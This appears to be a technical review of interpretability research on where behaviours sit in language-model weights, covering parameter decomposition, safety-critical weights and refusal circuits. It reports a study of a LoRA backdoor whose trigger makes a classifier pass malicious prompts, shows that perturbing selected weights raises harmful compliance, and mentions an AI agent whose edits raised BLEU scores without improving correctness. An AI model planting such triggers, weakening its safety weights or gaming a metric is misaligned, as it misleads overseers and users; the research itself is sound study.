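The first part reads the direction (1, 1) and writes (2, 1). The second reads (1, −1) and writes (1, −1). For the input (1, 1), the first part outputs 2 × (2, 1) = (4, 2) and the second outputs zero. For the input (1, −1), the first part outputs zero and the second outputs 2 × (1, −1) = (2, −2).

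Deleting the second part changes all four entries of the matrix, or 100% of the weights by the usual count, and raises the lower left entry from 0 to 1. But the output for (1, 1) is unchanged, and only the output for (1, −1) becomes zero. Setting just the top left weight to zero changes 25% of the weights but alters both outputs, to (1, 2) and (−1, −2).

The percentage of weights changed can therefore be a misleading measure of how much of a model's computation an edit affects. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting one rank-one part of a gate projection could change all 58.7 million entries in the matrix. That is 0.73% of the model's weights, over a thousand times as many as a cut of 0.0005%. But the part can be specified with one number for each row and column, which is 18,432 numbers, or about 0.0002% of the model's parameter count.

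This doesn't explain why tiny masks work, though. If a rank-one part were spread evenly over a gate projection, deleting 40,000 of the projection's entries would weaken that part by only about 0.07%. The mechanisms that tiny masks break must be either much more concentrated or very sensitive to small changes, as a bottleneck might be.

We can also split a matrix in more than one way. The matrix above is also the sum of a part that contains only its first column and a part that contains only its second. To choose between the two splits, we need to know what inputs the matrix receives. If they are always multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), each input uses only one part of the first split but both parts of the column split.

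### Adversarial parameter decomposition

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) search for such parts with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which trains a description of the model's weights without changing the model.

VPD has two forerunners. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) splits a network into components that are each as large as the network itself, which takes too much memory for large models. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) instead uses rank-one pieces of single matrices, called subcomponents, and tests them with random deletions. VPD adds deletions chosen to do as much damage as possible.

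Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements. The first is that the parts add up to the model's actual weights. VPD writes each matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, and a penalty keeps $\Delta$ small. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, because a model may fit more mechanisms into a matrix than it has dimensions.

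The second requirement, minimality, is that processing any one token should require few subcomponents. A separate neural network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent at each token. An importance of 0 means removing the subcomponent shouldn't change the model's output, and 1 means it has to stay. Training penalises high importance, so the method marks a subcomponent as important only if the output depends on it.

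Bushnaq and colleagues call the third requirement mechanistic faithfulness. VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, and the model's predictions should stay nearly the same for every allowed combination of these numbers. This is much stricter than requiring the predictions to hold when all the unimportant subcomponents are removed at once. If one of them raises a token's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the prediction unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it.

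Trying every combination is impossible, so VPD uses some random ones and some found by gradient ascent, which searches for the largest change in the predictions. Random combinations alone can miss large changes. Suppose VPD has marked 1,000 subcomponents as unimportant, but 500 of them each raise a token's score by 0.01 and the other 500 each lower it by 0.01. Random masks typically shift the score by only about 0.1, because the effects mostly cancel. An adversarial mask that removes only the 500 that raise the score lowers it by 5.

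Adversarial masks also prevent VPD from splitting one mechanism into many narrow versions, each for a particular context, and marking only one of them as important at a time. The masks can leave the other versions switched on, which would make the combined output much too large.

The fourth requirement is simplicity. A rank-one part is simple, but it can still combine two unrelated jobs, for instance by doing one when $v \cdot x$ is positive and the other when it is negative. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions. They therefore add a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent is important. A subcomponent that is fully important on $N$ tokens in a batch has a penalty proportional to $N\log_2(1+N)$. One that does two jobs on four tokens each has a penalty of 25.4, while two separate subcomponents have a total penalty of 18.6.

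### Mechanisms that span heads

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model they had trained themselves. Its MLPs have the older two-matrix design, so the experiment provides no evidence about gate projections. VPD used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average of 205 were needed per token.

The number of subcomponents VPD uses seems to depend on the model rather than the method's settings. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied how many were available, from half to four times the original number, VPD used 6,500 to 7,000 each time, by a slightly different count. In their comparison, transcoders, which replace MLPs with large sets of simple units, used more units whenever more were available.

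The description is far from complete. The model's loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.72 with all subcomponents switched on, but it rose to around 3.0 with only the important ones, a level the original model had reached after roughly a tenth of its training. A longer adversarial search could also still ruin the predictions, whose divergence from the original model's rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but the third requirement holds only against a limited search.

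In the second layer, every query and key subcomponent has weight in several of the layer's six heads. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this is only weak evidence that a mechanism spans heads. Nothing in VPD's training discourages a subcomponent from spreading across heads.

A deletion test is more convincing. One head in this layer gives most of its attention to the previous token, and several others do so more weakly. Deleting a single query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all of these heads, while deleting any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on it. Someone who studied the heads separately might have found one "previous token head" and several weaker copies, rather than a mechanism they share.

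In a second behaviour, the same query subcomponent works with a different key subcomponent to direct attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks. This fits the idea of a module that several behaviours use, although its function is something like "look back" and doesn't match any behaviour a user would recognise.

Some mechanisms are spread less widely across heads. One that detects phrases such as "it is" and "there are" is mainly in one head, with a smaller share in a second and almost nothing in the others. So heads are better units for some mechanisms than for others.

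### Tracing a prediction

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced individual predictions through the whole model. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for a small set of subcomponents that could support this prediction even under adversarial masks, and found a set of 150.

The two strongest pathways in this set are easy to interpret. One carries the information that a princess is female through the last layer's value and output projections. The other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. Deleting one output subcomponent at the end of the first pathway changed the model's top prediction to "his".

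A search without random or adversarial masks found a set of only six subcomponents. With everything else switched off, these six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the whole model does. But with adversarial masks the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six can't suppress the pathways that would predict something else. Even the larger set isn't complete, since a short adversarial search reduced the probability of "her" to 0.443.

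Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem probably affects much of the research on small subnetworks. It may also apply to sparse masks over single weights. Panigrahi and colleagues, for example, tested their grafts with the other weights fixed at their pretrained values, which is one of many settings an adversary could try. A graft can work well in that setting and still leave out much of what the fine-tuned model does.

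For "The prince lost", the search found 160 subcomponents, and 95 of them also appear at the same positions in the princess set. These 95 include the pathway from the verb, but not the one that carries femaleness. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents from the smaller prince set, the model predicted "his". The researchers take this as a hint that the male pronoun is the model's default.

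In a second case, the model closes a bracket, giving ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". The search found 158 subcomponents, most of which seem to specialise in predicting closing brackets or other closing marks. The two with the largest direct contributions belong to the down projections of the last two layers. So even a simple behaviour can depend on more than a hundred subcomponents in several places.

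### Editing one part

If subcomponents are real parts of the model, changing one should have a predictable effect. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues edited a subcomponent that responds to the first characters of emoticons. They replaced its write direction with one that strongly favours the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

The method's developers later used the same decomposition in an informal experiment to try to destroy the model's ability to predict German without harming its English. They trained a single number, a multiplier on one subcomponent of the last layer's value projection. About four tokens of German text were enough to find a negative multiplier that reduced German predictions to the level of guessing, while the loss on English text rose by less than 0.1. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds low-rank changes to a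 model's matrices, needed 32 German tokens to do as well.

The edit left French and Spanish almost intact, although the training had only protected English. It damaged Italian, apparently because the subcomponent also responds to Italian text. For comparison, the developers trained an unrestricted rank-one change to the same value projection. This also removed German, but it badly damaged French, Spanish and Italian. So the edit had to follow the right directions within the matrix as well as target the right matrix.

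The comparison somewhat favours the subcomponent, because VPD had already used a lot of text, including German, to find it. But the result illustrates the problem with counting weights. The experimenters adjusted only one number, the multiplier, which can change nearly 590,000 weights, about 0.9% of the model.

### Does it work in larger models?

A comparison from September 2026 is much less favourable to VPD. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) introduces a rival method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). Like VPD, ASPD splits matrices into rank-one parts, but it ties each part to a feature, a recurring pattern in the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features, finds which features are present at a token, and each of those features switches on one part.

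ASPD trains the active parts to reproduce the matrix's output, whereas VPD checks the model's final predictions. ASPD doesn't require the parts to add up to the original matrix or to withstand every combination of deletions. Cao and colleagues added similar requirements to a closely related method, PD Transcoder, and it generally did worse. ASPD's parts may therefore be useful for editing a model without faithfully describing its weights.

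To compare the methods, Cao and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output. They chose one or more of its features as targets, deleted the parts that they estimated would affect those targets most, and measured the change in every feature. They define

$$\text{localisation} = \frac{\text{change in the targets}}{\text{change in the targets} + \text{change in all other features}}.$$

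They then divided this by the localisation from deleting the same number of random parts. A ratio of 1 means the chosen parts did no better than random ones. The table gives the results for Qwen-3-8B.

| Method | One target: localisation | One target: ratio to random | Target sets of 1 to 50: localisation | Target sets of 1 to 50: ratio to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.053 | 6.7 | 0.044 | 11.1 |
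| PD Transcoder | 0.050 | 2.5 | 0.039 | 2.0 |
| VPD | 0.020 | 0.9 | 0.017 | 0.8 |

The ratios exaggerate the gap between ASPD and VPD. ASPD's localisation is about 2.6 times VPD's in both tests, but its ratios are 7 and 14 times as high because the random baselines differ. The figures imply that deleting random parts gave a localisation of roughly 0.008 or less for ASPD and about 0.02 for VPD. PD Transcoder had nearly the same localisation as ASPD but much lower ratios. Even with ASPD, about 95% of the total change fell on features that weren't targets. VPD's ratios still count against it, because choosing its parts carefully worked no better than choosing them at random.

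The test suits ASPD in some ways. Its targets are sparse autoencoder features, and ASPD learns its parts together with a different set of such features. The researchers also decomposed only one matrix in each model, which for Qwen was the output projection of one attention layer. Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed all the matrices of a small model together. Changing a single matrix in a deep model may barely affect the final predictions, which would give VPD little to learn from. Cao and colleagues see this as a weakness of VPD and tried adding a loss on the matrix's own output. This made VPD's parts slightly easier to interpret, but its editing ratios for Qwen reached only 1.1 and 0.9.

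VPD's training also seems to have failed on the larger models. Cao and colleagues gave a language model several examples of text that activate one part, plus one that activates a different part, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 57% of the time for ASPD's parts in Qwen and 22% for VPD's, while guessing would give 20%. The researchers made reasonable efforts to improve VPD's results. They ignored tokens on which a part had low importance, as Bushnaq and colleagues had done, and in a separate test they adjusted the sparsity penalty during training, but neither change helped much on the larger models.

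In GPT-2 small, ignoring tokens of low importance raised VPD's score on the odd-one-out test to 53%, but its editing ratio was still only 0.9. This makes it harder to dismiss the editing result as a test of a badly trained decomposition, and suggests that parts that are fairly easy to interpret may still be poor targets for editing. The comparison is good evidence that VPD doesn't yet scale, but weaker evidence against modules that cut across the usual units, because ASPD's more successful parts are also rank-one matrices.

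Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, to study how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Earlier researchers had worked out which heads the model uses to answer "Mary". ASPD found parts that match the known roles of these heads, and deleting one query part and one key part largely suppressed an attention pattern that the answer depends on. In this case, dividing the model into heads had already given a useful outline. ASPD uses the same features to switch on the query, key and value parts of a layer, so matches between parts in these three matrices aren't evidence that training created modules across them.

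### Interference between weights

Even if we had the right parts, their connections would be hard to read directly from the weights. A model represents many more things than its residual stream has dimensions, so the directions that represent them have to overlap. Suppose three tokens share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. A connection that raises the score of one token by 1 then lowers the scores of the other two by 0.5, whether or not this improves the prediction. Researchers call such side effects interference weights when they are useless or harmful to the model.

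Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread). They multiplied its matrices together to calculate about 331 million "virtual weights", each of which describes the direct effect of one unit on another. The units were tokens, positions and transcoder features.

For example, the model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output token is to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. It persists because other connections nearly always outweigh it.

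Turner and colleagues tested whether large virtual weights were usually important by measuring how much each weight changes the model's predictions and whether removing it would raise the loss. They found helpful and harmful weights at every size. The largest weights were sometimes the useful ones, as in a feature for Chinese text, but size wasn't a reliable guide. A weight's effect on the predictions was a better guide. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, and the weights with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful.

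The remaining connections were still too dense to interpret. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights helped on average, which would mean well over a hundred million helpful connections in a tiny model. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and features are the wrong units, and that the same model might be sparse in better ones. This fits the view that modules exist but researchers haven't yet found their boundaries. However, Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between VPD's subcomponents, which also communicate through the residual stream. Pruning can't simply remove this interference, because each virtual weight is a product of matrices that many other connections share, so no edit to the model's own weights deletes only one virtual weight.

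## Value, gate or down projection: whether studies agree on the place

So far, studies that use different methods haven't consistently found a behaviour in the same kind of matrix, though they should if it sat in only one kind. Studies have connected safety with value projections, down projections or the experts of mixture-of-experts models. In one study of a planted backdoor, the matrix that changed most was the gate projection in a small model and the up projection in a larger one. These results rarely contradict each other directly, because the studies differ in the behaviour, the model and the intervention.

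### Value projections in dense models, experts in the others

The main evidence for the value projection comes from Qi and colleagues, whose Expected Safety Impact (ESI) multiplies how steeply a model's safety changes with a weight by how far that weight is likely to move. They summed the scores in each layer of several models. In dense models, where every token uses all the weights, the value projections of the middle layers scored especially high, and the MLPs there also held many high-scoring weights. In mixture-of-experts models, the high scores were instead in the experts of the late layers.

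The noise test of ESI used 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. GPT-4o graded each model's answers from 1, a refusal, to 5, full compliance, and only a 5 counted as a safety failure. The table gives the failure rates with noise added to the top 1% of weights by each score, or to a random 1%. The last two models listed are mixture-of-experts models.

| Model | No noise | Random weights | Best of the other scores | ESI |
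|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 15.3% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (base model) | 55.1% | 55.1% | 56.0% | 78.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 20.1% | 21.2% | 47.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.2% | 3.5% | 10.5% | 24.2% |

The other scores included SNIP, Wanda and a plain gradient score. A model has to write a competent answer to get a 5, so the noise can't simply have left these models unable to answer competently. In Llama3-8B, adding noise to the top 0.1% of weights raised the failure rate to 42.4%. Much of the effect therefore comes from the highest-ranked weights, but these still number 8 million, about 200 times as many as Orgad and colleagues deleted from a model of the same size.

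These figures show that ESI finds weights that matter for safety, but not that the value projections matter more than the other matrices. Qi and colleagues added noise to the top-scoring weights wherever they were, never to one kind of matrix alone, so the pattern of scores is the only evidence for the value projection.

The number of value weights can't explain the pattern, because they make up only 1.7% of a model like Llama3-8B. The number of weights might matter more in the mixture-of-experts models, where the experts hold most of the weights and so contribute most of the terms to any total. The dense and mixture-of-experts models also differ in their training, so comparing them can't show that the architecture caused the shift.

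*How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (Karamat and Chamon, 2026) ranks the down projection highest for Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the value projection doesn't come first in every dense model, either.

### Training the high-scoring weights or leaving them alone

Qi and colleagues also used ESI to make models safer. Their first method teaches a base model without safety training to refuse harmful requests by training only the top 1% of its weights. After 100 steps on one set of example refusals, this cut Llama3-8B's failure rate on HarmBench from 41.2% to 7.4%. Training the whole model cut it to 5.9%, while training a random 1% of the weights cut it only to 34.8%.

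The random weights may have done badly because the training steps were small. Xu and Zhang found that random masks learn too little without unusually large steps, and Qi and colleagues used a low learning rate of 0.00002. Their optimiser, AdamW, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whether its gradient is large or small, so a weight can move by only about 0.002 in 100 steps. Over that distance, the weights with the largest gradients change the model most, and ESI favours those weights. With larger steps, the random weights might have done as well.

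The second method protects a model that already refuses harmful requests while it learns another task. Qi and colleagues describe it as freezing the safety-critical weights, but in their experiments they trained only the 10% of weights with the lowest ESI scores and froze the rest. Llama3-8B-Instruct's score on a set of school maths problems rose from 71.1% to 78.0%, and its failure rate on HarmBench barely changed, from 15.0% to 15.6%. Training a random 10% gave almost the same maths score, 77.8%, but the failure rate rose to 26.1%.

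So the low-scoring weights can learn a new task with little damage to safety. Freezing only the top 1% may not be enough, however. Training a random 10% of the weights, which includes only about a tenth of the top 1%, raised the failure rate by 11 percentage points. Either changing a few of the critical weights does a lot of damage, or many lower-ranked weights also matter. Neither method treats the value projections separately from other high-scoring weights.

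### A backdoor tested in three matrices

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested value and gate projections on the same behaviour, which allows a direct comparison. The test was part of diagnosing a backdoor, a hidden response that a model gives only when a trigger appears in the prompt. The backdoor was in a LoRA adapter, a set of changes that users can download separately and add to a model. With this adapter, Qwen2.5-1.5B labels prompts as malicious or harmless, and the trigger makes it label malicious prompts as harmless.

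Lelle first compared backdoored adapters with clean ones trained for the same task, to see which matrices the backdoor had changed most. Lelle then used a form of activation patching, running one backdoored and one clean adapter on the same 30 prompts, all containing the trigger. In the backdoored run, Lelle replaced the outputs of one kind of projection with the clean adapter's outputs, in four consecutive layers at a time. Before any patching, the trigger worked on 22 of the 30 prompts (0.733).

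The table shows how much larger the average change to each matrix was in the backdoored adapters. For the three projections that Lelle patched, it also gives the share of prompts on which the trigger still worked.

| Projection | Extra change, 1.5B model | Extra change, 7B model | Trigger response, best four layers (1.5B) | Trigger response, average over all positions (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
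| Query | 0.87% | 0.42% | not tested | not tested |
| Key | 1.14% | 0.13% | not tested | not tested |
| Value | 0.40% | 0.64% | 0.467 | 0.605 |
| Output | 1.40% | 1.06% | not tested | not tested |
| Gate | 2.91% | 0.77% | 0.100 | 0.371 |
| Up | 2.61% | 1.61% | not tested | not tested |
| Down | 1.87% | 0.86% | 0.033 | 0.276 |

In the smaller model the gate projections grew most, so Lelle suggested in an earlier version of the paper that the trigger works through them. Lelle dropped this idea after the patching experiment, in which the down projections had a larger effect, and now concludes that the MLPs in roughly the second half of the network carry the response together. The gate projections also changed most in the clean adapters, so training on this task seems to affect them most even without a backdoor.

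The patching result doesn't show that the backdoor is in the down projections. At the best positions, gate and down differed by two prompts, three against one. The down projections also had the larger effect on average, but the method gives them an advantage. The output of a down projection is the output of the whole MLP, so replacing it removes every change the backdoor made in that MLP, including changes in the gate and up projections.

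Suppose the backdoor raises a neuron's gate factor from 1 to 3 and its up value from 1 to 2 but leaves its down weights alone. The neuron's contribution rises from 1 to 6. Restoring only the gate factor lowers it to 2. Restoring the output of the down projection returns it to 1, although the down weights never changed.

The value projection was at a disadvantage because patching it leaves the backdoored adapter's attention pattern and output projection in place. A fair comparison with the down projection would have required patching the attention output projection, which Lelle didn't do. Lelle concludes that the attention value pathway plays no causal part. That seems too strong, because patching at the best position stopped the trigger from working on eight of the 22 prompts where it had previously worked.

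The clean adapter had also processed prompts containing the trigger, so its value vectors could still carry information about the trigger to later tokens. The test suggests that the backdoor's *changes* to the value projections contribute fairly little, but the model might still need those projections to pass information about the trigger to the MLPs.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the up projections grew most, followed by the attention output projections, ahead of both gate and down. The larger model may still use the same mechanism, because the gate and up projections are nearly interchangeable when gate inputs are large and positive. The ranking is less reliable at this size because adapters trained from different random starting points differed more from one another than backdoored adapters did from clean ones. Lelle didn't repeat the patching on the 7B model, so it is unknown whether its down projections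 would again have the largest effect.

### Recognising harm and writing a refusal

Attention and MLPs could also both matter because they handle different parts of the same behaviour. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* that attention mainly makes information about harm available and that MLPs turn it into a refusal. They compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their instruction-tuned versions.

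To measure recognition, they trained simple linear classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, using only what one attention layer or MLP adds to the residual stream. In all 36 models, the classifiers trained on attention outputs did better on average across layers than those trained on MLP outputs, with the largest advantage in the early layers. The MLPs' outputs also contained information about harm, but adding them to the stream didn't make harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate.

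For refusal, they converted the residual stream into token scores at each point, as if the model ended there, and calculated

$$R = \log \sum_{r \in \text{refusal}} e^{z_r} - \log \sum_{c \in \text{compliance}} e^{z_c},$$

where $z$ is a token's score and the two sums run over tokens typical of refusals and of compliant answers. A component "writes" refusal if $R$ rises when its output joins the stream. If refusal tokens go from half as likely as compliance tokens to twice as likely, $R$ rises by $\log 4$, or about 1.39. To exclude general shifts towards refusal, the researchers subtracted the average change on harmless prompts from the average change on harmful ones. By this measure, the MLPs wrote more refusal in total than attention did in all 18 instruction-tuned models.

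Post-training increased the refusal signal that the MLPs wrote in every pair of models, but it didn't systematically make harm easier to detect. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive refusal signal before post-training and 64% after it. The measure may overstate how late the MLPs contribute to refusal, because it counts only signals that already resemble output tokens. If an early MLP prepares a refusal in some other form, the measure doesn't count it until a later component converts it.

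Weng and colleagues therefore also inserted attention outputs from a harmful prompt into a run on a matched harmless prompt, which generally pushed the model towards refusal, and they tried the reverse. With the inserted outputs in place, they then restored the original outputs of a few later MLPs or, for comparison, the original attention outputs in the same layers. The table shows how much of the push each restoration removed.

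| Model | Restoring later MLPs | Restoring attention in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma4-12B | 82.8% | 19.2% |

A negative number means that restoring attention made the push stronger. Later MLPs therefore carry much of the effect in two of these models and less of it in Llama. In a related test, the researchers counted refusals in the models' written answers to 100 harmless prompts. Qwen3-8B refused 11 prompts normally, 39 with the inserted attention outputs, and 14 after the researchers also restored the MLPs. In Qwen3.5-9B, however, inserting the attention outputs left the count unchanged at 29, so this division between attention and later MLPs may not hold in every model.

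The exact choice of MLPs mattered less in Gemma than in Qwen3-8B. In Gemma, restoring a random set of later MLPs removed 74% to 84% of the push, compared with 82% to 87% for the selected set. In Qwen3-8B, the random set removed about 30% and the selected set 65% to 69%. Refusal in Gemma seems to depend on the later MLPs as a group, so it is less likely to have a small, precise location.

This two-stage account could reconcile some of the earlier findings. In Llama-3.1-8B, Weng and colleagues chose attention layers 10 to 17 of 32. These are middle layers, where Qi and colleagues found high-scoring value projections in dense models. If those projections pass on information about harm that many later MLPs use, each of their weights could have a large effect on safety even though the MLPs write the refusal. In Qwen3-8B, Weng and colleagues chose layers 16 to 19, which include the layer of the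 attention head that Frank identified as a gate for refusals. But Weng and colleagues tested whole attention layers and MLPs, so their results can't show whether the value projection is the important part of attention, or which of the three MLP matrices matters most.

### Editing an attention channel or an MLP neuron

Another possible guide is which components are easiest to edit. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) compares MLP neurons with attention channels by treating each as a single number multiplied by a vector written into the residual stream. Most of its editing experiments use a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small architecture, whose MLPs have no gate projection.

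A neuron has its own input weights, so editing one neuron can change both when it is active and what it writes. A value channel in an attention head takes a weighted average over earlier tokens, and the head's query and key projections determine the averaging weights for all 64 of its channels. Editing one channel's value weights therefore changes what the channel takes from each token, but not how much each token counts in the average.

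Oskin installed a new association in one spare neuron, which moved a chosen token from 578th to first place in the model's predictions. The edit increased the model's loss on other text by a quarter of one percent. For an edit that depends on an earlier word, Oskin built an attention head in layer 8 that marked where the word "did" occurred, and a neuron in layer 10 that read the mark and promoted the word "good". Where the head was active, "good" rose from 920th place to third, and elsewhere it fell slightly, from 1,751st to 1,816th.

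Both halves of such a pair are necessary. In a separate test, Oskin wrote a signal into the residual stream at layer 8. The signal alone improved an unrelated target token's rank by a factor of 1.1, a neuron built to read the signal had no effect alone, and the two together improved the rank by a factor of 3.5. An edit to attention can therefore fail even when the edited component works as intended, if nothing later in the model reads its output.

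How much of a signal's direction lasts to the end of the model also depends on the layer where it is written. A signal written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction, while one written in the last third kept up to eight tenths. Comparing matrices could therefore mislead if one was edited in earlier layers than the other.

None of this shows where the model stores the behaviours it learned in training. Oskin's spare neuron was unrelated to the new association before the edit. Neurons may be convenient places to add a behaviour because each one combines a condition and an output, whether or not existing behaviours are concentrated there.

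### Why the rankings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the scores. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, give an unusually clear example from a harmless behaviour. Asked for a number between 1 and 30, Qwen3-4B tends to favour 17. The researchers looked for the responsible neurons by comparing activations on this prompt with activations on prompts that gave a different range, such as 1 to 40. They then scored the same neurons in two ways:

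- The first score multiplied the difference in a neuron's activation by how directly its down-projection column favours one *first digit* over another.
- The second multiplied the same difference by a gradient that takes account of the *whole number* and of effects through later layers.

One neuron ranked first by the second score but 31st by the first. When Huang and Liu set its activation to zero and asked for a number between 1 and 40 in new wordings, the share of answers that were 17 rose from 2% to 77%. None of 100 random neurons with output weights of similar size raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.003. A search that kept only the top 20 neurons by the first score would have missed this neuron, even with the same model, prompts and activations. The example may be unusual, since the same search found no single neuron that met the researchers' criteria in Qwen3-14B or GPT-OSS-20B.

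Direct contributions can mislead for attention too. On one prompt, Huang and Liu changed the activation of the same neuron, then compared two ways of undoing the change in a later attention layer, replacing either the output of one head or the outputs of all the other heads. The two replacements contributed about equally to the next digit at that layer, but their final effects on its log-odds differed by 0.119. The difference shrank to 0.0025 when the researchers held the outputs of the next two MLPs fixed, so those MLPs had created nearly all of it.

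Whether a score uses signs can matter even more. Oskin attributed single predictions to neurons and attention channels in 18 models. Accounting for a prediction took between 3,000 and 200,000 components when contributions were counted by absolute size, but only dozens when they were measured against the net total, in which opposing contributions cancel. Components that push against a prediction can still affect what the model does when something else changes, so the smaller number isn't simply the correct one. ESI uses absolute values, so a matrix with many opposing weights can get a large total even if moving the whole matrix would have little effect. Signed totals of weight times gradient avoid this problem, but they are always equal for the value and output projections, and for the up and down projections, so they can't rank the matrices within either pair.

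The interventions also measure different things. Adding noise to a weight shows how sensitive the model is to changes in it. Patching one adapter's activations into another shows where their processing differs, but reveals little about parts that both adapters use in the same way. Training a set of weights shows what those weights can learn. A value projection could easily matter in the noise test and hardly at all in the patching test, even for the same behaviour in the same model.

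The studies examine different behaviours. Refusing a harmful request requires the model to recognise harm in many forms, and Weng and colleagues found that this information is already present before instruction training. Lelle's backdoor responds to a narrow trigger that training had only just added, in a model that only chose between two labels. It's not surprising that the backdoor left its main traces in the MLPs, and that result is weak evidence about where a chat model's refusals come from.

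Architecture can change a ranking even when the computation is similar. In Llama3-8B, four query heads share each block of value weights, so a value weight's gradient can be up to four times as large as it would be without sharing. This can move individual value weights up a ranking, but it can't raise the projection's total, because the projection has only a quarter as many weights. Value weights don't get this advantage in Llama-2-7B, which has no such sharing.

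Deleting whole neurons can't distinguish the gate, up and down projections, so differences between these matrices appear only when an intervention removes scattered weights, changes weights by small amounts or replaces activations partway through the MLP. Those differences depend on which intervention is used. The distinction between attention and MLPs is more meaningful, and some evidence suggests that they play different roles, at least for refusal. However, none of these studies shows that a behaviour is located in one kind of matrix.

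## Whether weights found on one task matter on another

If the weights found on one task form a module, they should also matter on other tasks that require the same function. Studies test for four kinds of generalisation, and success with one doesn't imply success with the others.

- New prompts for the same behaviour. If a mask or an edit fails on prompts that the researchers didn't use to find it, it fits their sample rather than the behaviour. Success rules this out, but a bottleneck would pass the test as well as a module.
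- Related behaviours. If weights found on one behaviour also affect a similar one, the two probably share a function. This is the most direct evidence for a module, as long as the weights don't affect everything else too.
- Unrelated tasks. A specific set of weights should have no effect here. If it has one, either its function is more general than the researchers thought or the tasks have something in common after all.
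- Other models. If the same weights matter in several models fine-tuned from one pretrained model, their role probably dates from pretraining. Models that started from different random weights can't be compared weight by weight, because neuron 507 in one has no counterpart with that number in the other. They can only agree on coarser facts, such as the kind of matrix or the depth.

### New questions and new wordings

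Orgad and colleagues chose which weights to prune using one dataset of harmful requests, and their masks also worked on prompts from another. Results are more mixed for weight-space programming, which Rikiya Takehi and others introduced in November 2026. In this technique, one language model, the editor, inspects another model's weights and rewrites some of them by direct calculation, without gradient training.

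*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports that the sparsest successful edits changed a few thousand weights and matched fine-tuning. But an edit carried over to another wording of the task only if the editor knew that wording would count towards its score. Since the editors could evidently write broader edits when they had a reason to, the other edits were narrow because of how the editors built them. Their narrowness isn't evidence that the model handles each wording with different weights.

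An edit can also raise a score on new prompts by changing something other than the intended behaviour. Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026), in *Scalpel and Brush*, had an AI agent edit a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model to raise its BLEU score, which measures how closely an answer's text matches a reference. Changing at most 0.0084% of the weights raised the score by 24% to 32% on unseen second-order differential equations and roughly doubled it on equations with polynomial right-hand sides. But the share of correct solutions, checked by substituting the answers back into the equations, didn't change. The edits had made the model write formulas in the style of the references. Someone who looked only at the BLEU scores might have concluded that those weights carry the skill of solving equations.

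### How far masks overlap

Many studies compare masks for different tasks instead of testing one task's mask on another. He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, did this while developing a way to merge several fine-tuned models into one. They simplified the grafting method of Panigrahi and colleagues and added a penalty on the size of the mask:

$$\min_S\; \ell\big(\theta_{\text{pre}} + \sigma(S)\odot(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}})\big) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma(S)\rVert_1.$$

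Here $\ell$ is the loss on the task, $\sigma(S)$ is the mask before rounding to zeros and ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large masks. On twelve language tasks, masks covering 1% of the model kept about 99% of the fine-tuned performance. Most pairs of masks had a Jaccard overlap below 5%. The pairs above 10% came from four sentiment-judging tasks, and fine-tuning had made nearly the same changes to the weights these masks shared.

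Two random masks of this size would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.5%, so 5% is low but ten times chance. At 5%, each mask shares almost a tenth of its weights with the other.

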